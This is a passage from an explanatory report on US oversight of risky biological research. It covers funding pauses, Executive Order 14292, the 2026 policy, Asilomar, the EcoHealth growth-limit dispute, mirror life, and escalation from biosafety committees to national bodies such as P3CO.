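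The pause mainly hurt the 11 projects that never received an exemption. Collins called them "probably obsolete", and any researchers who wanted to resume would probably have to apply again, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Fouchier hoped to resubmit his proposals, and Kawaoka planned new ones. But some of the 11 may have ended without any reviewer deciding that they were too dangerous.

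### Executive Order 14292 and the tuberculosis projects

More than a decade after the ferret experiments, nobody had yet demonstrated the central hazard. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the literature in *High Risk Research* (2026), and none of its sources identified an outbreak that had definitively resulted from gain-of-function research of concern. One of the eight experts it interviewed attributed the COVID-19 pandemic to such research "beyond a reasonable doubt", and another considered a laboratory accident possible. The eight split evenly over whether the research had helped to produce vaccines and treatments.

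President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025 without waiting for that evidence to improve. The order required funding agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government had a new policy. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting new proposals for such work. According to its *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 18 June, NIH would end support for such projects in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. Scientists had until 30 June to check their own work for anything NIH had missed.

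The order was much broader than the 2014 pause. It covered any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease, if the research sought or achieved one of seven outcomes and could have significant consequences for society. If NIH decided that a project met this definition, it would not consider a request for an exception like those that had released the MERS studies.

NIH suspended about 40 projects. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them. NIH had flagged 12 of those under the outcome concerning resistance to treatment. According to the group, most of the tuberculosis studies investigated how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium.

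NIH's staff and leaders disagreed about which projects to pause. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* includes a post on X in which NIH said its infectious-disease institute had identified projects that might meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function (dGOF) research. According to the post, the institute's staff then "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones met it and shortened the list. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. Treatment Action Group cites a Washington Post report that Memoli added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers had considered safe.

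These accounts are compatible. The staff were deciding which projects were dangerous, while Memoli wanted to list every project that might be dangerous and decide later. A broad first screening is reasonable if the decisions come quickly, because a safe project then loses only a few weeks. But NIH postponed the decisions until a new policy was ready. For the scientists in charge, being listed as a possible case had the same immediate effect as a finding that their work was dangerous.

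Researchers' professional organisations objected in a July 2025 letter, led by ASM, that the suspended work already received a high level of review. This is a weak argument against an order whose premise was that existing review was too lax. Treatment Action Group argued more persuasively that the projects studied existing drug resistance in a disease that kills about 1.3 million people a year. Stopping the research would be justified only if it added substantially to that danger, and NIH's public statements did not explain how it would.

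Memoli also sent the White House a letter flagging another 172 awards for possible suspension. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the number of paused projects was still 40 in September 2026, so NIH probably did not suspend most of them.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The policy that the order called for is dated 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. The United States Government lists seven outcomes that can make research with a biological agent dangerous:

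1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms from mirror images of life's normal molecules;
2. disrupting immunity or the protection that a vaccine gives;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other measures, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
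7. recreating an agent that no longer exists in nature.

The policy applies only if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a large loss of agricultural trade. The release of dangerous information can count too.

The 2025 definition covered only research that sought or achieved a listed outcome. The new ban adds research with a "substantial risk" of one, so it also applies to scientists who might produce a dangerous agent by accident. Work that "could potentially" lead to an outcome can still be funded after review.

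The policy does not define "substantial risk". The threshold for the "could potentially" class is presumably the "non-trivial likelihood" standard described earlier, although the policy applies that standard to slightly different wording. Under it, experts need not be confident that an outcome will happen, but an outcome they consider highly unlikely does not count.

That standard protects researchers from far-fetched objections, but it doesn't account for how bad the outcome would be. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of unintentionally producing a virus that could kill 10 million people, and the virus would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping. The expected toll is 10 deaths. Another experiment is certain to produce a milder virus that has the same chance of escaping but would kill 1,000 people, so its expected toll is one death. Experts might judge the first virus highly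 unlikely to arise, and the more dangerous experiment would then need no special review.

### From attestation to funding decision

The researcher first makes a written attestation, before applying for federal money. If the project might belong to either class, the lead scientist and an institutional committee complete an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The committee has at least five expert members, none with a conflict of interest. A designated institutional official certifies that the application is accurate, and false statements carry legal penalties.

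The funding agency then checks the attestations and looks for cases that the researchers missed. If it is considering a "potential" case for funding, the scientist and the committee must prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, including any changes needed to keep the experiment out of the prohibited class. A single independent third-party body reviews these documents for all the agencies and aims to finish within 90 days. An agency head can request a 30-day review only if there is a declared emergency or a matter critical to national security, and the potential benefits exceed the potential risks.

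The panel mainly checks that the project does not meet the definition of prohibited research, so much of its work will be deciding what that definition covers. The policy provides no appeal for researchers who lose. The panel is not entirely separate from government, because the funding agencies set it up and its members include officials as well as outside experts, but all members must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest.

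After the award, the institutional committee reviews the project at least once a year. If the work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.

The panel can audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. At the full rate, a single false attestation would have a 75% chance of escaping audit, and an institution that made ten would have about a 94% chance of having at least one examined. The panel could audit far fewer than 25%.

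A deliberately false attestation can cost an institution its current funding and make it ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The same penalties can apply if a scientist fails to recognise and report dangerous results that nobody expected. Because review takes months and the penalty for a mistake could last years, researchers have a strong reason to declare doubtful projects, and an equally strong reason to avoid them altogether.

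### A ban with a footnote

The policy's opening paragraph rules out the most dangerous research "in any circumstance". But a footnote to the definition of the prohibited class says that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, and that this benefit "should be weighed against the potential negative societal consequences".

The effect of the footnote depends on whether officials weigh a project's benefits while classifying it. Suppose a company wants to know whether a virus could evolve to escape its new vaccine, and the experiment would probably produce such a virus. If officials consider the benefits when they classify the project, a sufficiently valuable experiment might be exempt from the ban. The rule would then balance risks against benefits, even though it looks like a prohibition. If they classify the project only by its outcome and possible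 consequences, the ban applies and the footnote has no effect.

The first reading fits better with another passage, which states that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products. That reading also requires researchers to make a difficult judgement about benefits before they attest, and they risk penalties if officials disagree. The definition of the risk-reduction plan adds to the confusion, because researchers must submit this plan to get funding for "potential" cases, yet it is defined as not being a plan for allowing such research to take place.

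### Whether the review body exists

The agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to create the panel. The deadline for their guidance is less clear, because one part of the policy allows 180 days and another allows 120. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, which ended on 17 November. News coverage up to early December does not appear to report that the agencies have done either, so it is unclear whether the panel or the guidance exists.

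Under the policy, the research NIH suspended in 2025 stays suspended until the agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review process. Only then can flagged projects go forward for a decision. As in 2014, the pause ends when officials complete a procedure, and researchers cannot shorten it by producing evidence about their own projects. A deadline after which each project received its own ruling would have protected them better.

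### Too permissive or too restrictive

NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) presents the policy as a necessary correction in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. He describes it as the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives, with independent assessment of other risky projects and strong enforcement. The policy does correct two weaknesses of earlier rules. Researchers can no longer escape review because their agent is missing from a list, and a funding agency can no longer approve a risky project without an outside recommendation. A ban also does not require estimating an accident rate that Gryphon could not measure.

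ASM disagrees, CIDRAP reported, because it believes the prohibited categories are so broad that stopping research in them would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. The tuberculosis suspensions partly support this objection, because they show that officials can apply similar wording to research on an existing disease. But NIH paused those projects temporarily, and the new panel might allow many of them to resume.

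Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, goes further, arguing, according to 虎嗅网, that the government intended the policy to discourage all infectious-disease research. The policy's text does not establish that intention, and its stated aim is to stop only the most dangerous work. Still, it could plausibly have that effect, because a young scientist choosing between two projects has little reason to pick one that could bring a five-year funding ban on the whole university.

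Lipsitch has campaigned for tighter controls for more than a decade and gave the 2025 order cautious support, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. He complains that nobody can tell how strict the 2026 policy will be. The possibilities "range from too permissive to too restrictive", he told Science, in a passage that SEJ reprinted. If one official reads "substantial risk" as a probability above 50% and another reads it as 5%, the second would ban many experiments that the first would allow to reach the panel. The agencies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing worked examples of projects in each class, including some of the tuberculosis studies they have already suspended.

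## Conditional approval and experiments that settle the question

A pause stops safe and dangerous projects alike, and while it lasts, nobody learns much about the hazard. Unconditional approval lets researchers continue no matter what their experiments show. Conditional approval lets the work go ahead only with certain safeguards, within certain limits, or until a stated result appears.

The most common condition is a required level of containment. Reviewers can also limit the scope of a project, for example by allowing experiments on a weakened strain but not on the natural one. They can name a result at which the work must stop, or approve a project for a year and review it again before it continues.

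A stopping condition protects people only if a warning sign appears and somebody notices it early enough to prevent the harm. An experiment that might make a virus grow faster can give such a warning. The condition is much less useful when the danger lies in information, because by the time a result triggers it, the researchers already know what the reviewers hoped nobody would learn.

### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

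The best-known system of conditions came out of a dispute over recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study in reducing risk, begins in 1972 with Paul Berg's group at Stanford, which had built a molecule containing DNA from a virus that can cause cancer. The natural next step was to put the molecule into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but Berg postponed the experiment after another scientist, Robert Pollack, raised concerns.

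In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked other scientists to defer certain recombinant DNA experiments. They had no evidence that the work was dangerous, but nobody could predict how the new molecules would behave. The following February, roughly 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the deferred experiments could begin if the containment matched the estimated risk. They accepted that the first estimates would be largely intuitive and expected to revise them as evidence came in.

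The participants wanted two kinds of containment. Physical containment depended on equipment and working practices. Biological containment meant using bacteria so weak that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory, which would offer some protection even if a worker made a mistake.

NIH turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. Time's *Doomsday* described the four levels of physical containment. The lowest required ordinary laboratory precautions, for work such as putting harmless bacterial genes into *E. coli*, and the highest required sealed laboratories, for work with animal tumour viruses or primate cells. The guidelines also prohibited a few kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment.

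This system let research proceed before anyone knew whether the hazard was real, but the levels were based on guesses. For instance, the guidelines treated primate DNA as riskier than frog DNA because primates are more closely related to humans, not because anyone had seen primate DNA do more harm.

### The Cambridge review board

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at the third of the four containment levels, and some Harvard biologists objected. One argued in The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976) that NIH could not enforce many of its guidelines. Every level called for insect and rodent control, but ants infested the 50-year-old building where the critic worked, and nobody seemed able to get rid of them.

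In July 1976 the city council asked for a halt to work at the two highest levels and gave the question to a review board of residents. Its members included a nurse, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil company, but nobody who worked with recombinant DNA. The board spent months hearing scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the research under stricter conditions than NIH's, and the council passed an ordinance the next month.

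A board without specialists could easily misjudge a technical claim. But Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* pointed out that some scientists' careers depended on exploiting discoveries quickly, so they could gain from risks that most residents had no reason to take. Once residents had heard the experts disagree about the size of the risk, they were well placed to decide how much the city should accept.

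As one of its conditions, the board asked laboratories to check whether the experimental bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines. The guidelines were based on the assumption that weakened bacteria would die, and this check could have shown that the assumption was wrong before anyone became ill.

### The Rowe–Martin experiments

Some of the strictest rules rested on the fear that bacteria carrying the genes of a tumour virus could infect an animal with that virus. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, led a team that tested this directly with polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours in rodents. If bacteria could pass on a virus in this way, polyoma was likely to reveal it, because a tiny dose infects a mouse and a blood test can then detect the infection.

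The team put the full set of polyoma genes into weakened *E. coli*, fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. They also injected mice with the recombinant DNA alone and compared the results with infection by the ordinary virus. The guidelines required the highest level of containment for this work, even though the results might show that it was unnecessary. Few laboratories met that standard, and Time reported that NIH planned to begin its "worst case" experiments in a sealed trailer on its grounds.

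The results appeared in *Science* in March 1979. Mice fed or injected with living bacteria that carried a single copy of the viral genes did not become infected. Some forms of the purified recombinant DNA did infect mice after injection, but far less efficiently than the virus itself.

These experiments were much stronger evidence than a record without accidents. By 1978 American researchers had carried out more than 250 investigations using recombinant DNA. Even if none had caused harm, the formula used earlier for clean tests would show only that the chance of harm was below about 1.2% per investigation, and only for harm that somebody would have noticed.

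An animal experiment can set a much lower upper limit on the chance of infection because each animal receives so many bacteria. Suppose 100 mice each receive a billion bacteria and none becomes infected. The upper limit is 3% per mouse, but if each bacterium has an independent chance of causing infection, the limit is 3 in 100 billion per bacterium. A worker who swallowed 1,000 of them would have at most a 3 in 100 million chance of infection, assuming that people are no more susceptible than mice.

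Critics objected when others treated the results as proof that recombinant DNA was safe in general. The team had tested one virus in a weakened laboratory strain. The results did not show what would happen with a gene for a toxin or a hormone, or with bacteria better suited to living in the gut. The infections from purified DNA also showed that viral genes copied in bacteria could still be dangerous. The mice were protected because the bacteria did not deliver the genes to mouse cells, but another organism might deliver them.

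The critics were right about the limits of the evidence. The experiments justified weaker containment for tumour-virus genes in that strain, but reviewers needed separate evidence for other genes and organisms.

NIH began relaxing its rules before the Rowe–Martin results were published. By 1977, many infectious-disease experts had concluded that foreign DNA could not make the enfeebled strain cause epidemics. NIH made a major revision to its guidelines in December 1978 and then changed them about every three months. In January 1980 it moved most work with the strain to the lowest level of containment. The Rowe–Martin results therefore strengthened the case for a change already under way. Regular revision also allowed NIH to drop a precaution once the reason for it had weakened.

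### A growth limit for coronavirus research

A later NIH condition worked badly, although it looked more precise. In 2014 NIH began funding EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would spread to people. EcoHealth paid the Wuhan Institute of Virology to do some of the laboratory work.

In May 2016 NIH's infectious-disease institute asked EcoHealth whether its plans to make hybrid coronaviruses fell under the funding pause then in force. According to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), EcoHealth replied that it considered the hybrids highly unlikely to cause disease, but promised to stop and tell NIH if one grew faster than a stated limit or grew more efficiently in human airway cells. After an informal review by email, NIH decided that the pause did not apply and made the growth limit a condition of the grant.

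*NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, a report by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, points out that the condition repeated assurances EcoHealth had already given. The condition was also weaker than the original offer, because the version in the grant did not mention human airway cells.

The limit was "1 log", a tenfold increase, but NIH changed the rest of the wording from one award notice to the next.

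| Award notice | Trigger | What EcoHealth had to do |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | A hybrid grows more than ten times as much as its parent strain | Stop all experiments with the virus and send the data to NIH and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee |
| May 2017 | None, because NIH left the condition out by mistake | Nothing stated in the notice |
| June 2018 | A virus grows more than ten times as much as "wild type strains" | Notify NIH immediately; further work with the virus might need review by HHS |

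The 2018 version no longer required EcoHealth to stop. It also changed the basis of comparison without specifying which wild strains to use. If a hybrid grew 12 times as much as its parent but only 8 times as much as another natural strain, the two versions might lead to different conclusions.

### The disputed result

In August 2021 EcoHealth submitted its progress report for the year ending in May 2019. NIH concluded from it that certain hybrids had exceeded the growth limit in mice and had also killed substantially more of them. EcoHealth had never sent a separate warning. NIH does not believe the experiments were connected to the virus that causes COVID-19, so the dispute is about the growth limit.

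EcoHealth denied that the result had passed the limit. Its response appears in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*, a 2023 audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General. The laboratory had measured copies of the viruses' genetic material, which can come from dead or incomplete viruses, whereas virologists normally measure growth by counting infectious viruses. The difference appeared early in the experiment and had disappeared by the end. The experiment used few mice, and nobody repeated it.

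These objections exposed a gap in the condition, which did not specify what to measure or which day counted. A hybrid with 20 times as much genetic material as its parent on the second day and 1.5 times as much on the last would exceed the limit on the second day but not on the last. But this ambiguity was a reason to tell NIH about the result and ask, since the condition was meant to let NIH judge unexpected results. HHS notes that the Democratic staff of the House subcommittee that investigated the pandemic also found the growth had arguably exceeded the limit.

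EcoHealth also argued that it had already reported the experiment in the previous year's progress report, in April 2018. If so, NIH had the data for more than three years without objecting. But waiting for an annual report would not meet a requirement for immediate notice. NIH told the auditors it could not determine whether the two reports described the same experiment. According to HHS's later memorandum, NIH's experts thought it more likely that the experiments were different.

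The original laboratory notebooks might have settled this. NIH asked for them in November 2021 and again in January 2022, but EcoHealth did not have copies. It forwarded the requests to Wuhan and received nothing. Its agreement with the institute lacked a required clause guaranteeing access to the records. EcoHealth replied that NIH had cut off the institute's funding 18 months before the first request, and that political tension between the United States and China had made communication almost impossible. That helps explain why EcoHealth couldn't get the notebooks in 2021, but it could have asked for copies while the work was going on.

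The later progress report was due at the end of September 2019 and arrived almost two years late. EcoHealth said that NIH's online system had locked it out after NIH renewed the grant. NIH's logs showed no lockout and showed EcoHealth using the system on 72 days during the period. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, gave another explanation in an October 2021 email, writing that after the renewal "we assumed we didn't need to" file the report.

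NIH was also at fault. Its own rules required staff to follow up within 30 days of a missed deadline, but staff did not ask for the report until July 2021. The auditors, who did not judge the science, agreed with NIH that a progress report did not count as immediate notification, but they found no evidence that NIH had ever defined how or when EcoHealth should give such notice. NIH promised to define this.

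HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years in September 2023. It suspended EcoHealth in May 2024 and, after considering its responses, barred it for five years in January 2025. Under HHS's *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025), the ban runs through 14 May 2029, although U.S. Right to Know reports that the organisation has since dissolved. HHS cited EcoHealth's failure to give immediate notice, its late report, its claims about the lockout and the repeated experiment, and its weak efforts to obtain the records. These penalties may deter others, but they came years too late to stop the experiment.

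### What an enforceable condition needs

A workable condition would have named the comparison strain and specified how and on which days to measure. Biosafety staff have similar trouble with vague rules. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) analysed a two-day workshop at which 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed a US policy issued in 2024. Participants warned that two institutions could interpret the same wording differently, and asked for precise definitions and practical examples.

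The condition should also name the person who takes the measurement. In the EcoHealth case, scientists in Wuhan produced the data, Daszak had promised to pass on any warning, and NIH depended on both. A biosafety officer who did not work on the project could have measured the growth and sent the raw data straight to NIH with copies of the notebooks, so that nobody would need to request the notebooks years later.

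A condition that requires action "immediately" should give a specific deadline. The 2026 US policy sets one of 24 hours, but the scientist still has to recognise that the work meets a complicated definition. A numerical threshold for when the rule applies would leave less room for a convenient interpretation.

Finally, work should stop automatically when the measurement passes the limit, and restart only when the funder agrees in writing. Payments could likewise stop the day after a report's deadline if the report hasn't arrived. In EcoHealth's case, NIH renewed the grant in July 2019, two months before the report was due, and took almost two years to notice that it was missing.

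Automatic stops will produce false alarms. If a laboratory makes 20 comparisons, and random variation gives each a 5% chance of appearing to cross the limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A reading past the limit should therefore first lead to a short hold while somebody repeats the measurement. Researchers also have less reason to dispute a reading that delays them by a week than one that ends their grant.

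### When the test would create the hazard

Even a well-written condition cannot help if the first warning might be the disaster itself, as with mirror life. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things consistently use one form of each. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either. The group thought scientists were probably at least a decade away from making one, and recommended that nobody do so unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life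 would not pose such dangers. The recommendation made no exception for organisms with built-in safeguards.

The signatories included David Relman, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's H5N1 paper, and Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who gave up her own project to build a mirror cell. Adamala's support carries some weight because it went against her research interests.

Sceptics consider the danger too distant and speculative to justify restrictions now. A mirror bacterium might starve in nature, because much of the food would have the wrong handedness. They also worry that fear of mirror organisms will hold back research on mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Supporters of a ban reply that both kinds of organism can use some nutrients, and that their proposal would not restrict most work on mirror molecules.

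The two sides have more trouble agreeing about intermediate steps. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to build proteins, would help chemists make mirror molecules but would also bring a mirror cell closer. Gillum and colleagues noted that the US National Academies were reviewing mirror life in 2025. The 2026 US policy includes mirror organisms, but that does not determine how far research on their components should go.

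Sceptics could reasonably ask how anyone will learn whether the fear of mirror bacteria is justified if nobody may build one. Rowe and Martin could test their hazard because polyoma already infected mice, so an escape would have added little to the existing danger. A mirror bacterium that escaped during a safety test might cause the disaster that the test was meant to rule out.

The break-even method from earlier can show when such a test is worth running. Let h be the probability that the hazard is real, r the chance that the organism escapes during the test, L the loss if a dangerous organism escapes, and B the benefit of the research if it proves safe. If the test would settle the question, and the alternative is never to do the research, the test is worthwhile when

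(1 − h) × B > r × h × L

Suppose the research would save 10,000 lives if it proved safe, a disaster would kill a billion people, and h is 10%. The expected benefit is 9,000 lives. If the chance of escape is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 100,000 lives, so nobody should run the test. The test would be worthwhile only if the chance of escape were below about 1 in 11,000.

Safer experiments could change this result by first lowering the estimate of h. Researchers can study how immune defences respond to mirror molecules without making anything that reproduces. If such work lowered h to 0.1%, the test would be worthwhile as long as the chance of escape was below about 1%. But isolated molecules may not behave like a living cell, so the lower estimate would need to allow for the chance that the argument behind it was wrong.

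Supporters of a ban have the stronger case on whole organisms, because a mistake could be irreversible and most of the expected benefits come from molecules that are not alive. Their case is weaker for mirror ribosomes, where the drawbacks of a ban would be more immediate and the danger depends on several further steps. It is also unclear who would decide that the evidence was compelling enough to lift a ban. Without a body to make that decision, the ban could continue indefinitely even if the safer experiments gave reassuring results.

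## Escalation from local committees to national bodies

A research institution's biosafety committee makes most of the decisions about what safety precautions its scientists must take. Escalation means passing a case from that committee to a higher or wider body, such as NIH or a panel of its parent department, HHS. Sometimes a rule requires this, for example when a committee wants to relax the containment for a dangerous virus. Reviewers can also choose to escalate a project because it worries them or is beyond their expertise. Sometimes a journalist, campaign group or member of Congress forces escalation by pressing a national body to examine a project.

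Outsiders usually learn about an experiment from a paper, an interview or a request for records, and by then it may be finished. A case can reach a national body before the work starts if a rule requires referral or a worried reviewer refers it.

### What a biosafety committee can decide

Under the current NIH Guidelines, an institutional biosafety committee needs at least five members, two of whom must have no other connection with the institution. The committee can approve work and set the containment even for research that NIH does not fund because, as Wolinetz explains, an institution that receives NIH support for genetic engineering must apply the guidelines to all such research there.

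The guidelines cover only work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so they do not require a committee to review an experiment on an unmodified natural pathogen, however deadly. Many institutions send such work to their committees anyway. Wolinetz attributes this to local policy and a culture of responsibility. It also depends on how much money the institution gives the committee.

A local committee needs NIH's approval before lowering the containment for any project. The NIH director must also approve the deliberate transfer of drug resistance to bacteria, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). Institutions must report serious accidents and violations to NIH.

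NIH therefore checks committees that want weaker precautions, but not those that want stricter ones. NIH officials also told GAO that they would not fund a proposal without approval from the institution's committee. A proposal with that approval still has to pass NIH's own review. This arrangement guards against permissive committees, but a researcher who thinks a committee is too cautious has to challenge it through a separate process.

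Members of a local committee know the building, the equipment and often the people, and they can inspect a laboratory the same week. But they work for an institution that wants the grant, they may work alongside the applicant, and few will have reviewed a project that could start a pandemic.

### How often committees refuse

Nobody appears to publish a national count of the projects that biosafety committees reject. GAO reported in 2026 that the HHS agencies also did not publish how many pathogen projects they had turned down because of risk. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials said their agency had never denied funding or approval to a pathogen project for that reason.

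A committee with no refusals on record could be approving everything, but it could also be effective. Officials at the FDA, NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told GAO that their committees withhold approval until the researcher has dealt with every concern. Suppose a committee receives 100 proposals. It approves 60 as written and 35 after changes, and returns five with questions. Three of those five are never resubmitted. The committee's refusal rate is zero, although it has changed or stopped 38 projects.

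Published minutes might show which kind of committee an institution has. Institutions that receive NIH money for this research must post minutes online for committee meetings held since 1 June 2025. In August 2026 NIH proposed a standard template with three sample motions: approve a project as it stands, approve it subject to changes, or defer it until the researcher supplies more information. The samples are only illustrations, but none is a motion to reject. If committees follow them closely, readers will not be able to tell whether a project was stopped or only delayed.

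A more informative record would set out what the researcher first proposed and what the committee changed. Secrecy is a weak reason not to count refusals, since the Federal Select Agent Program already publishes how many restricted experiments it approved and denied each year without revealing anyone's methods.

### The Wisconsin Ebola case

A national body can correct a local committee's decision, as NIH did in a dispute at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2006 and 2007. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who later led one of the two H5N1 teams, was developing a weakened form of the Ebola virus that scientists could study more safely. The university's biosafety committee approved work with the virus's genetic material at biosafety level 3, but NIH concluded that its guidelines required level 4, the highest. The university had no level 4 laboratory, so the work there had to stop. The dispute became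 public in September 2007, when the Sunshine Project, a watchdog group, released records of the case.

The local committee's view was understandable because the project was meant to make a virus that could not spread normally, but that claim still needed evidence. If a committee lowers the containment because a virus ought to be harmless, and it isn't, the laboratory's workers are the first people at risk. Under NIH's approach, the precautions for natural Ebola applied until somebody had shown that the altered material needed less. This rule treats work as hazardous until shown otherwise, and a national body decides when the evidence is good enough.

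NIH was well placed to overrule the committee because the disagreement was narrow. NIH had written the guidelines that assigned containment levels to particular agents, so it did not have to estimate the probability of an outbreak or decide whether the research was worth doing. It could also give the same answer to the next university that asked. But work had begun at the lower containment level before NIH corrected the committee, so the requirement to consult NIH had not protected anyone during that time.

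### NIH's draft policy of August 2026

NIH's proposed replacement for the guidelines would change what committees review and what they must escalate. The table is based on a comparison by NIH (2026) and the text of the draft. Risk groups rank agents by danger, from 1 (least dangerous) to 4 (most dangerous).

| | Current guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Laboratory research with biohazards, including natural pathogens and toxins, but not genetically modified plants |
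| Lowering containment | NIH must approve every case | NIH must approve first requests for agents in risk groups 3 and 4; committees decide for group 2 and where NIH has already allowed it |
| Approval by one member or a subgroup | Not allowed | Allowed for listed types of lower-risk work |
| Accidents | Institutions report serious ones to NIH; the public can request the reports | Institutions report serious ones to NIH within 24 hours and post all incident reports online |
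| Commitment by the institution | Registers its committee and updates NIH every year | Gives a written assurance, which NIH must approve, for up to four years |

Routine cases would then stay local, leaving NIH more time for difficult ones. When NIH allowed lower containment for a dangerous agent, it would publish the decision so that other committees could rely on it. The Wisconsin request would still have gone to NIH, because Ebola is in group 4.

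NIH's draft would also require committees to escalate some cases because of uncertainty. A committee could not approve work with an emerging, novel or animal-borne agent that has no risk group or recommended containment level until NIH had set one. The committee could then add precautions but not remove any. This trigger suits undemonstrated hazards better than a list of known dangers does, because it applies before anyone knows how dangerous the agent is.

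The draft would still leave room for argument, because its definition of a novel agent includes chimeras, which combine material from different organisms or strains. If a scientist makes a hybrid from two versions of a familiar virus, one committee might decide that the familiar virus's containment level applies, while another might decide that the hybrid has no assigned level and has to go to NIH. NIH would then rule only on containment, not on whether the experiment should take place.

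Approvals would last no more than three years, after which the researcher would need a completely new review. Institutions could also send confidential reports of near misses to a new national data centre. NIH would not use the reports against an institution unless an infection or a release into the environment had occurred. The reports could supply some of the figures on human error that Gryphon could not find.

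CITI Program, a provider of research-compliance training, points out that committees would still need two members from outside the institution. Those members can represent the institution's neighbours, but they depend on the committee's scientists for technical advice. NIH recommends, but would not require, that a quorum include at least one of them.

NIH stopped taking comments on its proposed policy on 19 October 2026 and had apparently not published a final version by early December. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version, so the existing guidelines still apply.

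### How the P3CO panel worked

The national review that followed the funding pause considered whether the government should fund an experiment at all, a question that biosafety committees mostly do not address. HHS had reviewed some H5N1 proposals at department level since 2013. Its 2017 framework, known as P3CO, extended this review to other pathogens.

The framework defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is probably highly virulent, highly transmissible and capable of spreading uncontrollably among people. Such a pathogen counted as "enhanced" if it resulted from an increase in transmissibility or virulence. The framework excluded natural pathogens, however dangerous, as well as surveillance and vaccine development.

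The agency considering a grant, not the researcher, referred the project to the panel. It first had to decide whether the project was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced pathogen. At NIH's infectious-disease institute, which handled nearly all such work, a programme officer looked for possible cases and an internal committee decided which to refer. The panel then made a recommendation. The agency could reject it but had to report its decision to the panel and the White House science office.

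The panel used eight criteria. The science had to be sound, the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic, and the benefits had to justify the risks. There had to be no feasible, equally effective method with less risk. The researchers and their institution had to be capable of working safely and responding to accidents, and they had to plan to communicate the results responsibly. The funding had to allow continuing oversight, and the research had to be ethically justifiable.

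These requirements are sensible, but the one about alternatives excludes less than it appears to. Suppose an experiment would save 100 lives but cause 20 expected deaths, while a safer method would save 90 lives and cause 0.2 expected deaths. The safer method is better by almost 10 lives. But because it is not "equally" effective, it would not rule out the riskier experiment, which also passes the test of benefits against risks. A panel that wanted the better result would have to compare the two methods directly.

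### Four referrals in seven years

By September 2022, almost five years after the framework began, the panel had received three proposals, all involving influenza. NIH had first funded two of them in 2013, and both had already been identified under the 2014 pause. The panel reviewed them in 2018 and NIH let them continue. Only the third was a newly identified case. The panel found it acceptable with extra safeguards, but the researchers then changed their methods so that the project no longer involved an enhanced pathogen, and NIH funded the new version.

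By July 2025, the number of projects referred to the panel had risen to four. According to the government website that GAO consulted, researchers had modified three of them or removed parts to make them acceptable, and the fourth had not received funding. NIH told GAO that it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the 15 agents covered by the dual-use rules. Most of that work would not have made anything more dangerous, so these figures do not show what share of the projects that needed referral were referred.

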